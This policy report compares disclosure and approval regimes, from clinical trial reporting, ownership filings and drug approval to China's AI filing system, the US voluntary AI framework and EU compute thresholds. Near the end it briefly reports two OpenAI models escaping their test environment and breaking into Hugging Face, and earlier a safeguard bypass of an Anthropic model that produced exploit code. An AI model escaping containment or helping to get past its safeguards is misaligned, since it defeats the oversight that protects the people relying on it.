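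Sponsors disagreed for a decade about which trials the law covered. A detailed rule settled most of these disagreements from January 2017, and the first results under it were due a year later. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) identified 4,209 trials in the full register with results due by 16 September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of these trials (40.9%), and late postings brought the total to 2,686 (63.8%). The on-time share had not improved since July 2018.

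Small and inexperienced sponsors were less likely to report on time. After allowing for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were nearly 12 times higher for the quarter of trials whose sponsors had registered the most studies than for the quarter whose sponsors had registered the fewest. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. If the smallest sponsors reported one trial in five on time, odds 12 times higher would mean three in four. Industry sponsors also reported on time more often than universities. Trials sponsored by the US government itself had the lowest rate, 31.4%.

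Stephanie Agu and Heidi Gertner, lawyers who advise sponsors, said that many researchers may not know about the reporting duty or may lose track of the deadline, and that they tend to think of publication as a journal article (quoted in Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*). Forgetfulness is a weaker explanation for large companies. DeVito and colleagues found that industry sponsors were more likely than others to report by the deadline, but that their overdue trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported.

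The missing results were probably not a random sample. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examined trials behind approved neuropsychiatric drugs. Among 101 trials from before the 2007 law took effect, researchers had published all 72 with positive results but left 10 of the other 29 unpublished. If researchers are still less likely to report non-positive results under the reporting duty, a register with 64% of the results could give a misleading picture of a drug.

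The law allows fines of $10,000 a day, adjusted for inflation. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion by September 2019. They found no record that the FDA had enforced the rule, and the agency had told them that it preferred voluntary compliance. Al-Faruque reports that the FDA's tracking page shows no fines in the five years to April 2026.

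An internal analysis that the FDA described in 2026 found no results for 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the duty. That is better than the 36% in 2019, although the two counts may define the covered trials differently. On 30 March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It has also begun to name offenders. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports letters in October to Duchesnay and Addex.

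### Who owns American companies

Criminals can hide money behind a company if nobody has to say who owns it. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small American companies, and foreign ones registered to do business in the country, to name their "beneficial owners", the people who ultimately own or control them. Reports went to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, and stayed confidential. Each owner had to supply a name, date of birth, address and identity document, according to the Treasury inspector general's *Beneficial Ownership Information Report* (2026). Wilfully failing to file could lead to two years in prison.

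FinCEN opened its filing system on 1 January 2024. Companies formed that year had 90 days to file, while older ones had until 1 January 2025. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told Congress that the bureau had published guidance in 11 languages and held more than 55 public events. About 430,000 reports had arrived by then. The Tax Adviser's *BOI update* reported that 6.5 million of an expected 32 million had arrived by early November, many of them from new companies with the shorter deadline.

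A federal court in Texas suspended the duty nationwide on 3 December. CFO Brew's *While courts weigh in, some businesses file beneficial ownership voluntarily* (2025) reports more than 14.5 million filings by 16 January 2025, nearly 4.5 million of them after the suspension. About 10 million, or 31% of the expected number, had therefore arrived by 3 December, four weeks before the deadline. Some 3.5 million of these came in the last month, compared with an average of about 650,000 a month before that. The approaching deadline evidently prompted many of the filings, as the present-bias model would predict.

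Some companies filed even after the suspension made filing voluntary. The chief legal officer of a filing service told CFO Brew that many clients had spent months working out who controlled their companies and wanted to be done with it. Most of their burden had been learning what the rule required, and they had already done that. Other companies had their reports ready but held off filing.

We cannot know how many companies would have filed if the deadline had not been disrupted. The filing total is an imperfect measure of compliance because FinCEN's estimate of covered companies was rough and a company may file more than once. But the administrative burden is well documented. FinCEN had estimated first-year labour costs of $21.7 billion, an average of about $670 per company. By the end of 2025, its contact centre had opened more than 355,000 enquiries. Staff explained the rules but would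 not tell a company whether the rules applied to it. The inspector general also received complaints about scammers who posed as officials and asked filers for money or information.

The Supreme Court lifted the suspension in January 2025. A second Texas judge had ordered another suspension that month, but lifted it in February. By then the government had changed. On 26 March 2025, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) exempted every domestic company. FinCEN said that these companies' reports would not be "highly useful" to investigators and that most of the companies were legitimate small businesses. It also conceded that it had never been able to do the analysis needed to put a value on the reports.

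GAO, Congress's audit agency, reports in *Illicit Finance* (2026) that the exemption cut the number of covered companies from about 32.5 million to about 124,000. Foreign companies had filed only about 15,000 reports by March 2026, 11 months after their deadline. That is around 12% of the companies still covered. The comparison is rough because a foreign company with only American owners has nobody to report.

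GAO also found that database searches by the law enforcement agencies in a pilot scheme rose until September 2024, fell sharply in October and mostly stayed low through March 2026. FinCEN blamed the lawsuits and rule changes for the drop, but it came two months before the first Texas order. Three of the six agencies have since left the scheme.

In August 2026 the Treasury made the exemption permanent and said it would delete the data it held on Americans. According to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, FinCEN issued the final rule on 11 August and it took effect on publication three days later. The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) reports that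 FinCEN plans to finish the deletion by February 2027. The exemption stands for now, but Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that a win for the states could restore the reporting duty.

### Does a benefit explain who files?

Copyright owners who renewed gained 28 more years of protection, while companies that reported their owners gained only safety from a penalty. People might file more readily when they get something for it. In a small extension of the switching-cost model, a person who knows about a duty files if B + p × F is greater than C, where B is the benefit of filing, p is the chance of a penalty, F is its size and C is the burden of filing.

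| Filing | Benefit to the filer | Cost of not filing | Share that filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright renewal | 28 more years of protection | Loss of the copyright | About a quarter to a third of books; over half of films |
| EU data-processing notice | None | Varied by country | Unknown |
| Clinical trial results | Little for most sponsors | Fines, none on record | 41% on time and 64% in all by September 2019 |
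| US ownership report | None | Fines and prison for wilful failure | About 31% four weeks before the main deadline |

The simple hypothesis fails, because copyright renewal brought the clearest benefit and still had a low filing rate. The benefit varied by owner. A film studio might expect years of income from a renewed film, while the author of a forgotten novel could expect none, so for that author even a small filing cost exceeded the benefit. Failing to renew also broke no law. A low filing rate under a benefit rule may mean that owners are filing only for valuable works, whereas under a penalty rule it means that people are breaking the law.

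Penalties deter little when the chance of a fine is close to zero. A sponsor that reports trial results a year late could in theory owe $3.65 million. Even a 1% chance of that fine is an expected cost of $36,500, probably enough to justify the paperwork. But a sponsor that has noticed the FDA doesn't fine anybody expects to pay nothing. Most sponsors reported anyway, so habit, conscience, reputation or fear of future enforcement must have mattered.

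Clinical trials allow a better comparison because the same register holds filings that benefit researchers and filings that don't. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* reports that from 2005 the leading medical journals would publish a trial only if its researchers had registered it before enrolling patients. Deborah Zarin, who directed the register, and colleagues counted 13,153 registered trials in May 2005 and 22,714 in October. Most researchers have had no comparable reward for posting their results.

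Companies posted results when they had a reason to. Zou, Becker and colleagues found that sponsors had reported results for all 41 of the post-2007 trials in their sample, compared with 10 of the 101 earlier ones. All these trials supported drugs that the FDA approved, and an applicant for approval has to certify that it has complied with the register's rules. A company seeking approval is unlikely to antagonise the agency by failing to report results. The sample is small, though, and firms that win approval for a drug are probably better organised than the average sponsor. Registering a trial is also less work than tabulating its results, so the benefit to companies cannot fully explain their compliance.

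The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the hypothesis, that a benefit raises filing when most filers want it and cannot get it any other way. Hadfield's proposal for a registry of advanced AI models would deliberately create such a benefit by penalizing commercial buyers who failed to check that a model was registered. Hadfield compares this to employers' duty to check that new workers may legally work in the country. American ownership reports might have become useful in a similar way, because the law allowed banks to consult the database with a company's consent. But FinCEN had not opened it to banks when it exempted domestic companies, and banks still had to collect the same information themselves when a company opened an account.

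### Millions of small filers, or a dozen large firms

Most of the problems with ownership reports came from the number of filers. FinCEN had to find and instruct 32.5 million companies, many of them with no lawyer and no previous contact with the bureau. It couldn't look into each missing report, and it couldn't easily tell whether a company that hadn't filed was a shell hiding money or a hairdresser who hadn't heard about the requirement. The EU's data protection authorities had the same difficulty and also lacked a good estimate of how many organisations should have filed.

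A register of a dozen large firms is easier to enforce, because the authority can identify the firms from newspapers and telephone any that haven't filed. Each firm has lawyers, and the burden of filing is trivial compared with its other costs. The record of the largest clinical trial sponsors suggests that such firms will mostly file on time.

But a high filing rate means less when so few firms must file. If eleven of twelve firms file, compliance is 92%, and the missing firm may be the one with something to hide. Industry trials are usually filed on time, but those that are late tend to stay missing, which suggests that large firms' failures to file are more often deliberate than small firms'.

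The authority also depends on what firms choose to put in their reports. An outsider can see when a report is missing, but not when a firm has left something out of a report it filed. Research on the older duties offers little help here because most of it counts filings. DeVito and colleagues, for instance, checked whether sponsors had posted results but did not assess the quality of those results.

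## Does silence from the regulator mean yes or no?

A company that files an ownership report can keep trading whether or not an official reads it. Silence matters much more when the company needs approval before it can start. Under deemed approval, the company can go ahead unless officials object by a deadline, which puts pressure on them to act in time, whereas under affirmative approval it has to wait until they say yes. American lawmakers switched from deemed to affirmative approval for drugs in 1962 and for new chemicals in 2016.

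### Drugs

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No law had required the company to test the mixture. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to send the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before they sold it. If the agency did not object within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180, the manufacturer could start selling the drug.

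The company had to assemble the evidence, and the agency had 60 days to find what was wrong with it. In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, and the file went to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer. She thought the safety evidence was too thin. Whenever the 60 days were about to end, she told the company that its application was incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. The application was still pending in November 1961, when a German doctor linked the drug to severe birth defects. Richardson-Merrell withdrew it the following March. Thalidomide harmed an estimated 10,000 babies or more worldwide, very few of them American.

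Kelsey had in effect turned a rule that treated silence as approval into one that treated it as refusal. A reviewer with a heavier workload or less courage might have let the deadline pass. In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which bar companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approves it. The statute gives the agency 180 days to decide, but a company can no longer sell the drug just because the agency misses that deadline.

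The effect of changing the silence rule is hard to measure because Congress raised the standard of proof at the same time, requiring companies to show in controlled trials that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the amendments had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market each year. Critics replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962 and had also fallen in other countries. Even if Peltzman was right about the total, much of the drop came from the new trials, so his figure overstates the effect of the silence rule alone.

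Delay became a problem at the FDA, which by the late 1980s was taking more than two years to review a typical drug application. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund extra reviewers, and in return the agency has committed to target dates for its decisions. Approvals became much faster, but if the agency misses a target date, the company still cannot sell the drug until it is approved.

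### New chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a chemical that was not on the agency's inventory. If the EPA took no action within that period, which it could extend to 180 days, production could start. Unlike a drug company, a chemical company did not have to run safety tests first. To demand tests, the EPA had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people would be exposed to large amounts of it. Without test results, the EPA often could not show either.

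GAO reported in 2005 that only about 15% of companies' notices for new chemicals contained any health or safety test data. The EPA had acted to reduce the risks of some 3,600 of the 32,000 new chemicals submitted, or 11%. The other 89% include both chemicals that reviewers had screened and thought harmless and chemicals they knew too little about to oppose. Under deemed approval, outsiders can't tell the two groups apart.

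Congress reversed the rule in 2016. The EPA must now reach a finding on every new chemical, and the company may not start production until it does. If the agency misses the 90-day deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait. The change took effect immediately and covered notices already under review, and by early 2017 about 600 cases were backlogged. GAO found in 2023 that the agency was still routinely missing its deadline. Manufacturers complain that new chemicals, some safer than the ones they would replace, wait for review while the old ones stay on sale.

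An example with invented figures compares the losses a slow regulator causes under each rule. Suppose companies submit 100 products a year, 5 of which are dangerous. Reviewers catch every dangerous product they check, but they can check only 60 in time. Under deemed approval, the other 40 go ahead unchecked, and on average 2 of them are dangerous. Under affirmative approval, the 40 wait, and on average 38 of them are harmless. If a dangerous product does harm H and delaying a harmless one costs D, the average loss is 2H under deemed approval and 38D under affirmative approval. Affirmative approval leads to smaller losses when H is more than 19 times D, so if a delay costs $1 million, a dangerous product would have to do more than $19 million of harm.

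Thalidomide passes that test easily, while an ingredient in floor polish may not. Having more reviewers also changes the result, because fewer files go unread and the losses under either rule shrink. So does the authority's ability to withdraw a product soon after trouble appears, which makes H smaller but is possible only for some products.

### Mergers below the threshold

American merger law also uses a waiting period. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger above a size threshold must notify the antitrust agencies and then wait, usually for 30 days. If the agencies do nothing, the companies may complete the deal. This is weaker than full deemed approval because the agencies' silence does not make the merger lawful, and they can still sue to undo it later. Companies planning a merger below the threshold do not have to notify the agencies.

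In 2001 Congress abruptly raised the threshold for reporting mergers from $15 million to $50 million. The standard for an illegal merger did not change, so the amendment isolates the effect of the duty to notify. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) uses a difference-in-differences design to compare changes among newly exempt deals with changes over the same period among deals that companies still had to report. Among the newly exempt deals, investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the reduced scrutiny.

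After 2001, a small deal could still be illegal, but the agencies were unlikely to learn about it in time. Companies evidently noticed that p, the chance of a penalty in the filing model above, had fallen almost to zero.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that more mergers need not mean more harm, since the study did not measure prices or quality. Wollmann, in *How to Get Away with Merger*, later measured quality in kidney dialysis in the United States. Exempt mergers there almost completely escaped enforcement. They left local markets more concentrated, and patients' hospitalisation and death rates got worse. This answers Stapp's objection for one industry, though dialysis is an unusually local business in which patients need treatment several times a week and cannot easily shop around.

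Companies can also arrange a deal so that the duty never applies. Research summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) concluded that companies successfully manipulate deals to avoid antitrust scrutiny. In a recent case, Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to technology from Groq, a smaller AI chipmaker, and agreed to hire its key staff without buying the company. The two apparently made no merger filing. According to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia's chief executive in March 2026, suggesting that the deal was structured to avoid notification, which the merger rules forbid.

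An AI rule with a threshold encourages similar behaviour. A developer could train a model slightly below a compute limit, or reach the same capability using methods that the limit does not count. Wollmann's result also suggests that regulators would find this hard to detect, because nobody has to report the activity they would need to see.

### China's filing system

China requires providers of many public AI services to complete a *bei'an*, usually translated as "filing" or "record-filing". The word suggests a notice that the authority keeps on record without reviewing it, and the earliest version for algorithms was close to that. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's survey of Chinese AI rules, explains that the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require filing and a security assessment for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning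 those that could sway or organise large numbers of people. Providers may submit the algorithm filing up to ten working days after the service starts.

Generative AI services go through a longer procedure under interim measures in force since August 2023. The provider first tests its own model against a government standard. Among other things, human checkers must find at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set it ought to answer. The provider then sends the results, a description of its training data and a list of blocked keywords to the cyberspace office of its province. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model themselves before passing the case to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. If the Administration is satisfied,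 it issues a filing number.

A company that builds an application on a model with a filing number completes a lighter registration with the local office, which can rely on the review of the underlying model. Live products from both model suppliers and application builders must display the model's name and number prominently or on the product page. This arrangement puts most of the burden on the few hundred companies that supply models and gives everyone else a reason to use a model that the state has already examined.

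Both lists are growing fast. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 national filings and 435 local registrations by the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 the totals were 1,245 and 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The national list gained 497 filings in those ten months, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Local registrations are growing even faster. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 46 for January and February, and the regulator's notice lists 224 for September and October.

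The order of events is the best evidence that the filing works as approval. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but limited it to invited users for more than five months. It opened the service to the public on 31 August, as soon as the first group of companies had clearance. The interim measures contain no clause that lets a provider launch if officials fail to answer, so a service stays closed until they do. Approval also seems to cover particular uses. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) lists a November 2026 headline reporting that Apple's AI features had completed filing for tablets and laptops, two years after their American launch. Apple also had to find a Chinese partner for its models, so the filing cannot explain the whole delay.

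Other evidence makes the system look less restrictive than drug approval. The regulator cleared more than 130 services in two months, so it is not spending years on each. The duty also doesn't apply to companies that use a model only internally. But the notices count completed filings and leave out applications, so outsiders cannot calculate how many providers the regulator refused or how many gave up. A high count therefore shows that many companies got through, but it is weak evidence of how hard it was.

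### The American voluntary framework

The United States has taken nearly the opposite course on paper. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

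An earlier draft set the access period at 90 days. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a law and security publication, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due, after calls from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. One objection to the draft was that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement.

The order as signed is even milder than the EU's two-week notice for large models, because a developer that tells the government nothing breaks no rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that this could leave gaps, for example if major developers declined to take part or reviewers had too little time to find the risks.

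On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, inside or outside the country. Anthropic had released the models on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for selected partners in cyber defence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everybody.

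Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code that exploited one. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including competitors' products, could do the same. It still trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. On 26 June the government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called the regulatory environment "ad hoc".

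Anthropic is an interested party, and its claim that the bypass was minor rests on its own evidence. But the government published no standard that anyone could use to check either side's view. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the directive a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts".

On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

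Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare. Conner gave the reasoning two months earlier in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. No single step creates a licence, but the government decides the standard, chooses who gets early access and has shown that it can force a model off the market. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor will ask the government before it releases anything, so the programme is not voluntary in practice.

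The think tank is a critic of the Trump administration, and its argument needs testing. The Anthropic episode came before the framework, which agencies did not finish until August. The export controls also worked as a recall, since Fable 5 could lawfully launch on 9 June without the official approval a drug would need. Two episodes in one month are thin evidence of a permanent system.

Still, the threat of a recall can have the same effect as a licence. Suppose that waiting for the government's answer costs a developer $10 million, while a sudden withdrawal would cost $200 million in refunds and lost customers. The developer should wait if it puts the chance of withdrawal above 5%. OpenAI waited twelve days, during which the government's silence meant no, although no statute gave it that meaning. Conner's description is therefore accurate for GPT-5.6. It is unclear whether it holds for later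 models, because outsiders do not know which ones went through the process.

Under a published licensing scheme, companies would at least know what they had to prove and by when. By early November the administration had not published the framework. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement reached after a freedom of information lawsuit. Large companies have read the rules, but most open-source developers have not, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Learning what a rule requires is part of its administrative burden, and some developers have no way to learn what this framework requires.

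Secrecy also makes it harder to tell who is making the decision. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Conner worries that a president could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's for political reasons. Conner proposes that Congress grant a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

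### Should models be unlawful until someone approves them?

The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale would give the government this power openly. They propose "unlawfulness by default" for high-risk AI, under which a developer could not deploy a system until it had shown that the system was, among other things, accurate, secure and free of unlawful discrimination. Today, a person wrongly refused a loan or a job by an algorithm has to find out that an algorithm was involved, work out what went wrong and prove it. Because the developer already has the data and the engineers, Malgieri and Pasquale want it to meet the burden of proof before anyone is harmed. Their rule would also be what contract theorists call a penalty default, because a company could escape it only by revealing what it knows.

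For the most advanced models, the case for requiring approval rests more on the size of the possible harm. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that approval regulation for frontier AI deserves serious consideration, but recommends urgent preparatory steps first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that government should be able to block a model that independent assessors find too dangerous, provided that the law guards against favouritism. Some of the groundwork may already exist. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* says the June order ruled out an "FDA for AI" but set up the government test of dangerous capabilities that a mandatory system would need.

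In a 2024 paper, *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubted that drug approval could simply be copied for AI. A drug is a fixed molecule with a stated use, and a trial can measure its effects on patients. A general-purpose model has no single use, and its developer or customers can change it after release. Carpenter and Ezell also point to harms so unfamiliar that nobody can estimate their probability. In the example of the 100 products, the regulator then knows neither H nor the number of dangerous products, and it may have no trial that can tell the dangerous ones from the safe ones. The paper leaves room for approval later, once regulators have learned from other rules and evaluators have better tests.

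The FDA's record with AI fits this reading. By May 2024 it had authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Each has a defined purpose, such as finding fractures on X-rays, so reviewers can compare its answers with the correct ones. Approval under Malgieri and Pasquale's scheme would be easiest for systems of this sort, including those that score loan or job applicants.

Defenders of "permissionless innovation", a phrase associated with the policy writer Adam Thierer, want new technology to be lawful by default, with courts and existing law dealing with harms as they appear. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock) cites Thierer as an example of the libertarian writers who would leave AI to the market. The argument is strongest where H, in the example above, is small. People blame an agency for approving a dangerous product but rarely notice when it delays a useful one, so officials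 have a reason to move more slowly than the public would want. Requiring approval also favors companies that can afford it, because small developers cannot spread the cost over many customers. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel 2026) raises the further concern that America would be copying a system of state control.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether harm can be undone. Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 from every user at once because the model ran on computers that the company or its partners controlled. A government that can order a hosted model withdrawn quickly has less need to approve every release, although stolen passwords and dangerous recipes remain in circulation after the model is gone. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot withdraw them. The case for approval before release is therefore strongest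 for open models, whose developers include many of the people least able to pay for approval.

Deemed approval after a fixed review period would be a compromise, since a company would know the longest it might have to wait to launch. The risk is that the period ends before the evidence arrives. The government's evaluators have up to 30 days with a covered model, half the time that the 1938 law initially gave the FDA. The evidence that confirmed Kelsey's doubts about thalidomide emerged about fourteen months after the application came in.

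## What must developers of the largest models report, and have they done so?

Officials can't examine a new model unless they know that a company is training one. Since 2023, the United States, the European Union, California and New York have each tried to find out by placing duties on developers whose training runs pass a compute threshold, since a developer can calculate its total compute without testing the model. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the main threshold in the other three rules. The four rules also require quite different information, and the US federal rule no longer exists.

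### The American order of 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its reporting requirements relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. Until the department defined these models more precisely, the requirements covered those that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to describe their training activities, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave.

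The order also required anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second to report its location and computing power. That capacity takes roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading product at the time, and a cluster that size running at full speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. With both kinds of report, the department could have compared the companies that owned such clusters with those that had reported a model.

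The department sent developers a pilot survey in early 2024. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to notify it every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. A company that had reported once would have had to keep filing for another seven quarters, if only to confirm that it had nothing to report, which would have let officials distinguish a developer with no new training run from one that had stopped reporting. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies.

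President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never finalised the rule. Answers to Defense Production Act surveys are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how well companies complied. The duty may have applied to few finished models. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from public information, put xAI's Grok 3 above 10²⁶ operations, but that model came out in February 2025, after the order was revoked.

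### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Evaluating capabilities takes time, and the result depends on the test, so legislators added a shortcut: a model is presumed to have high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

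The two-week period for notifying the Commission can start long before the model exists. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission asks developers to estimate a model's total training compute before they begin a large training run, and a developer that expects to cross the threshold must notify then. The total includes later fine-tuning and the compute used to generate artificial training data. The Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate within 30%. A company that estimates 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations in good faith therefore does not have to notify, even though the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵.

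A developer contesting the presumption might show, for instance, that an expensive training run produced a model well behind the leading ones. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This power matters for models that became very capable with little compute. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria for designation. According to the Commission's text of Article 52, the provider of a model designated on these criteria may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The article contains no matching clause for a provider that crossed the compute threshold and failed to rebut the presumption.

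A provider that stays silent gains only time, because the Commission can impose the same classification later. The delay depends on how quickly the Commission finds out. Outsiders can't observe training compute directly, so groups such as Epoch AI infer it from published papers, chip purchases and the model's behaviour. Their estimates are reasonably good for famous companies but much worse for those that publish little.

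According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents.

### Enforcement in the EU since August 2026

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It has also opened a complaint tool for the public, a channel for companies that build on other firms' models, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool may be the most useful for finding models that providers have not notified to the Commission, because an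 employee may know a model's compute total, which outsiders can only estimate.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their extra duties. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) counts more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and notes that the Commission did not publish the full list.

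TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two lines of questioning in the first letters Brussels sent under the AI Act. One concerns the safety of the most advanced models. The other concerns copyright and transparency, and focuses on companies that stayed out of the AI Office's voluntary talks or had not published the required summary of their training content. If the blog's account is right, some providers had not met a requirement that had applied for a year and that anyone could check by visiting a website.

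It is harder to check whether developers have notified the Commission. Article 52 sets no date for the first version of the Commission's public list of systemic-risk models, and it lets the Commission protect trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or any count of notified models. The AI Office must have a working list, since it knew which providers should get the additional questions, but outsiders cannot tell how many of those providers had sent a notice and how many the office identified on its own.

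IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025) covers the companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of showing compliance. The list doesn't show which companies train the largest models, because some signatories train only smaller ones and Meta, which trains very large ones, refused to sign in 2025. Tech Jack Solutions, a vendor's site, names Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations.

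Once the official list appears, outsiders will be able to compare it with Epoch AI's count, which had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by June 2025. Data protection authorities under the 1995 directive never had such an independent count. The comparison would still be rough, because Epoch's figures are estimates, some of those models were never on sale in the EU, and models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

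### Models that never reach the market

A serious incident in July 2026 tested how much developers disclose under these duties. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 高 quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

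虎嗅网 explains why the Act might not have required anything better. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. A model that a company tests internally and never intends to release may therefore be exempt from both the notice and the duty to report incidents. This is debatable because the two-week notice can fall due during training, so the Act evidently covers some unfinished models, apparently those that a company plans to sell in the EU.

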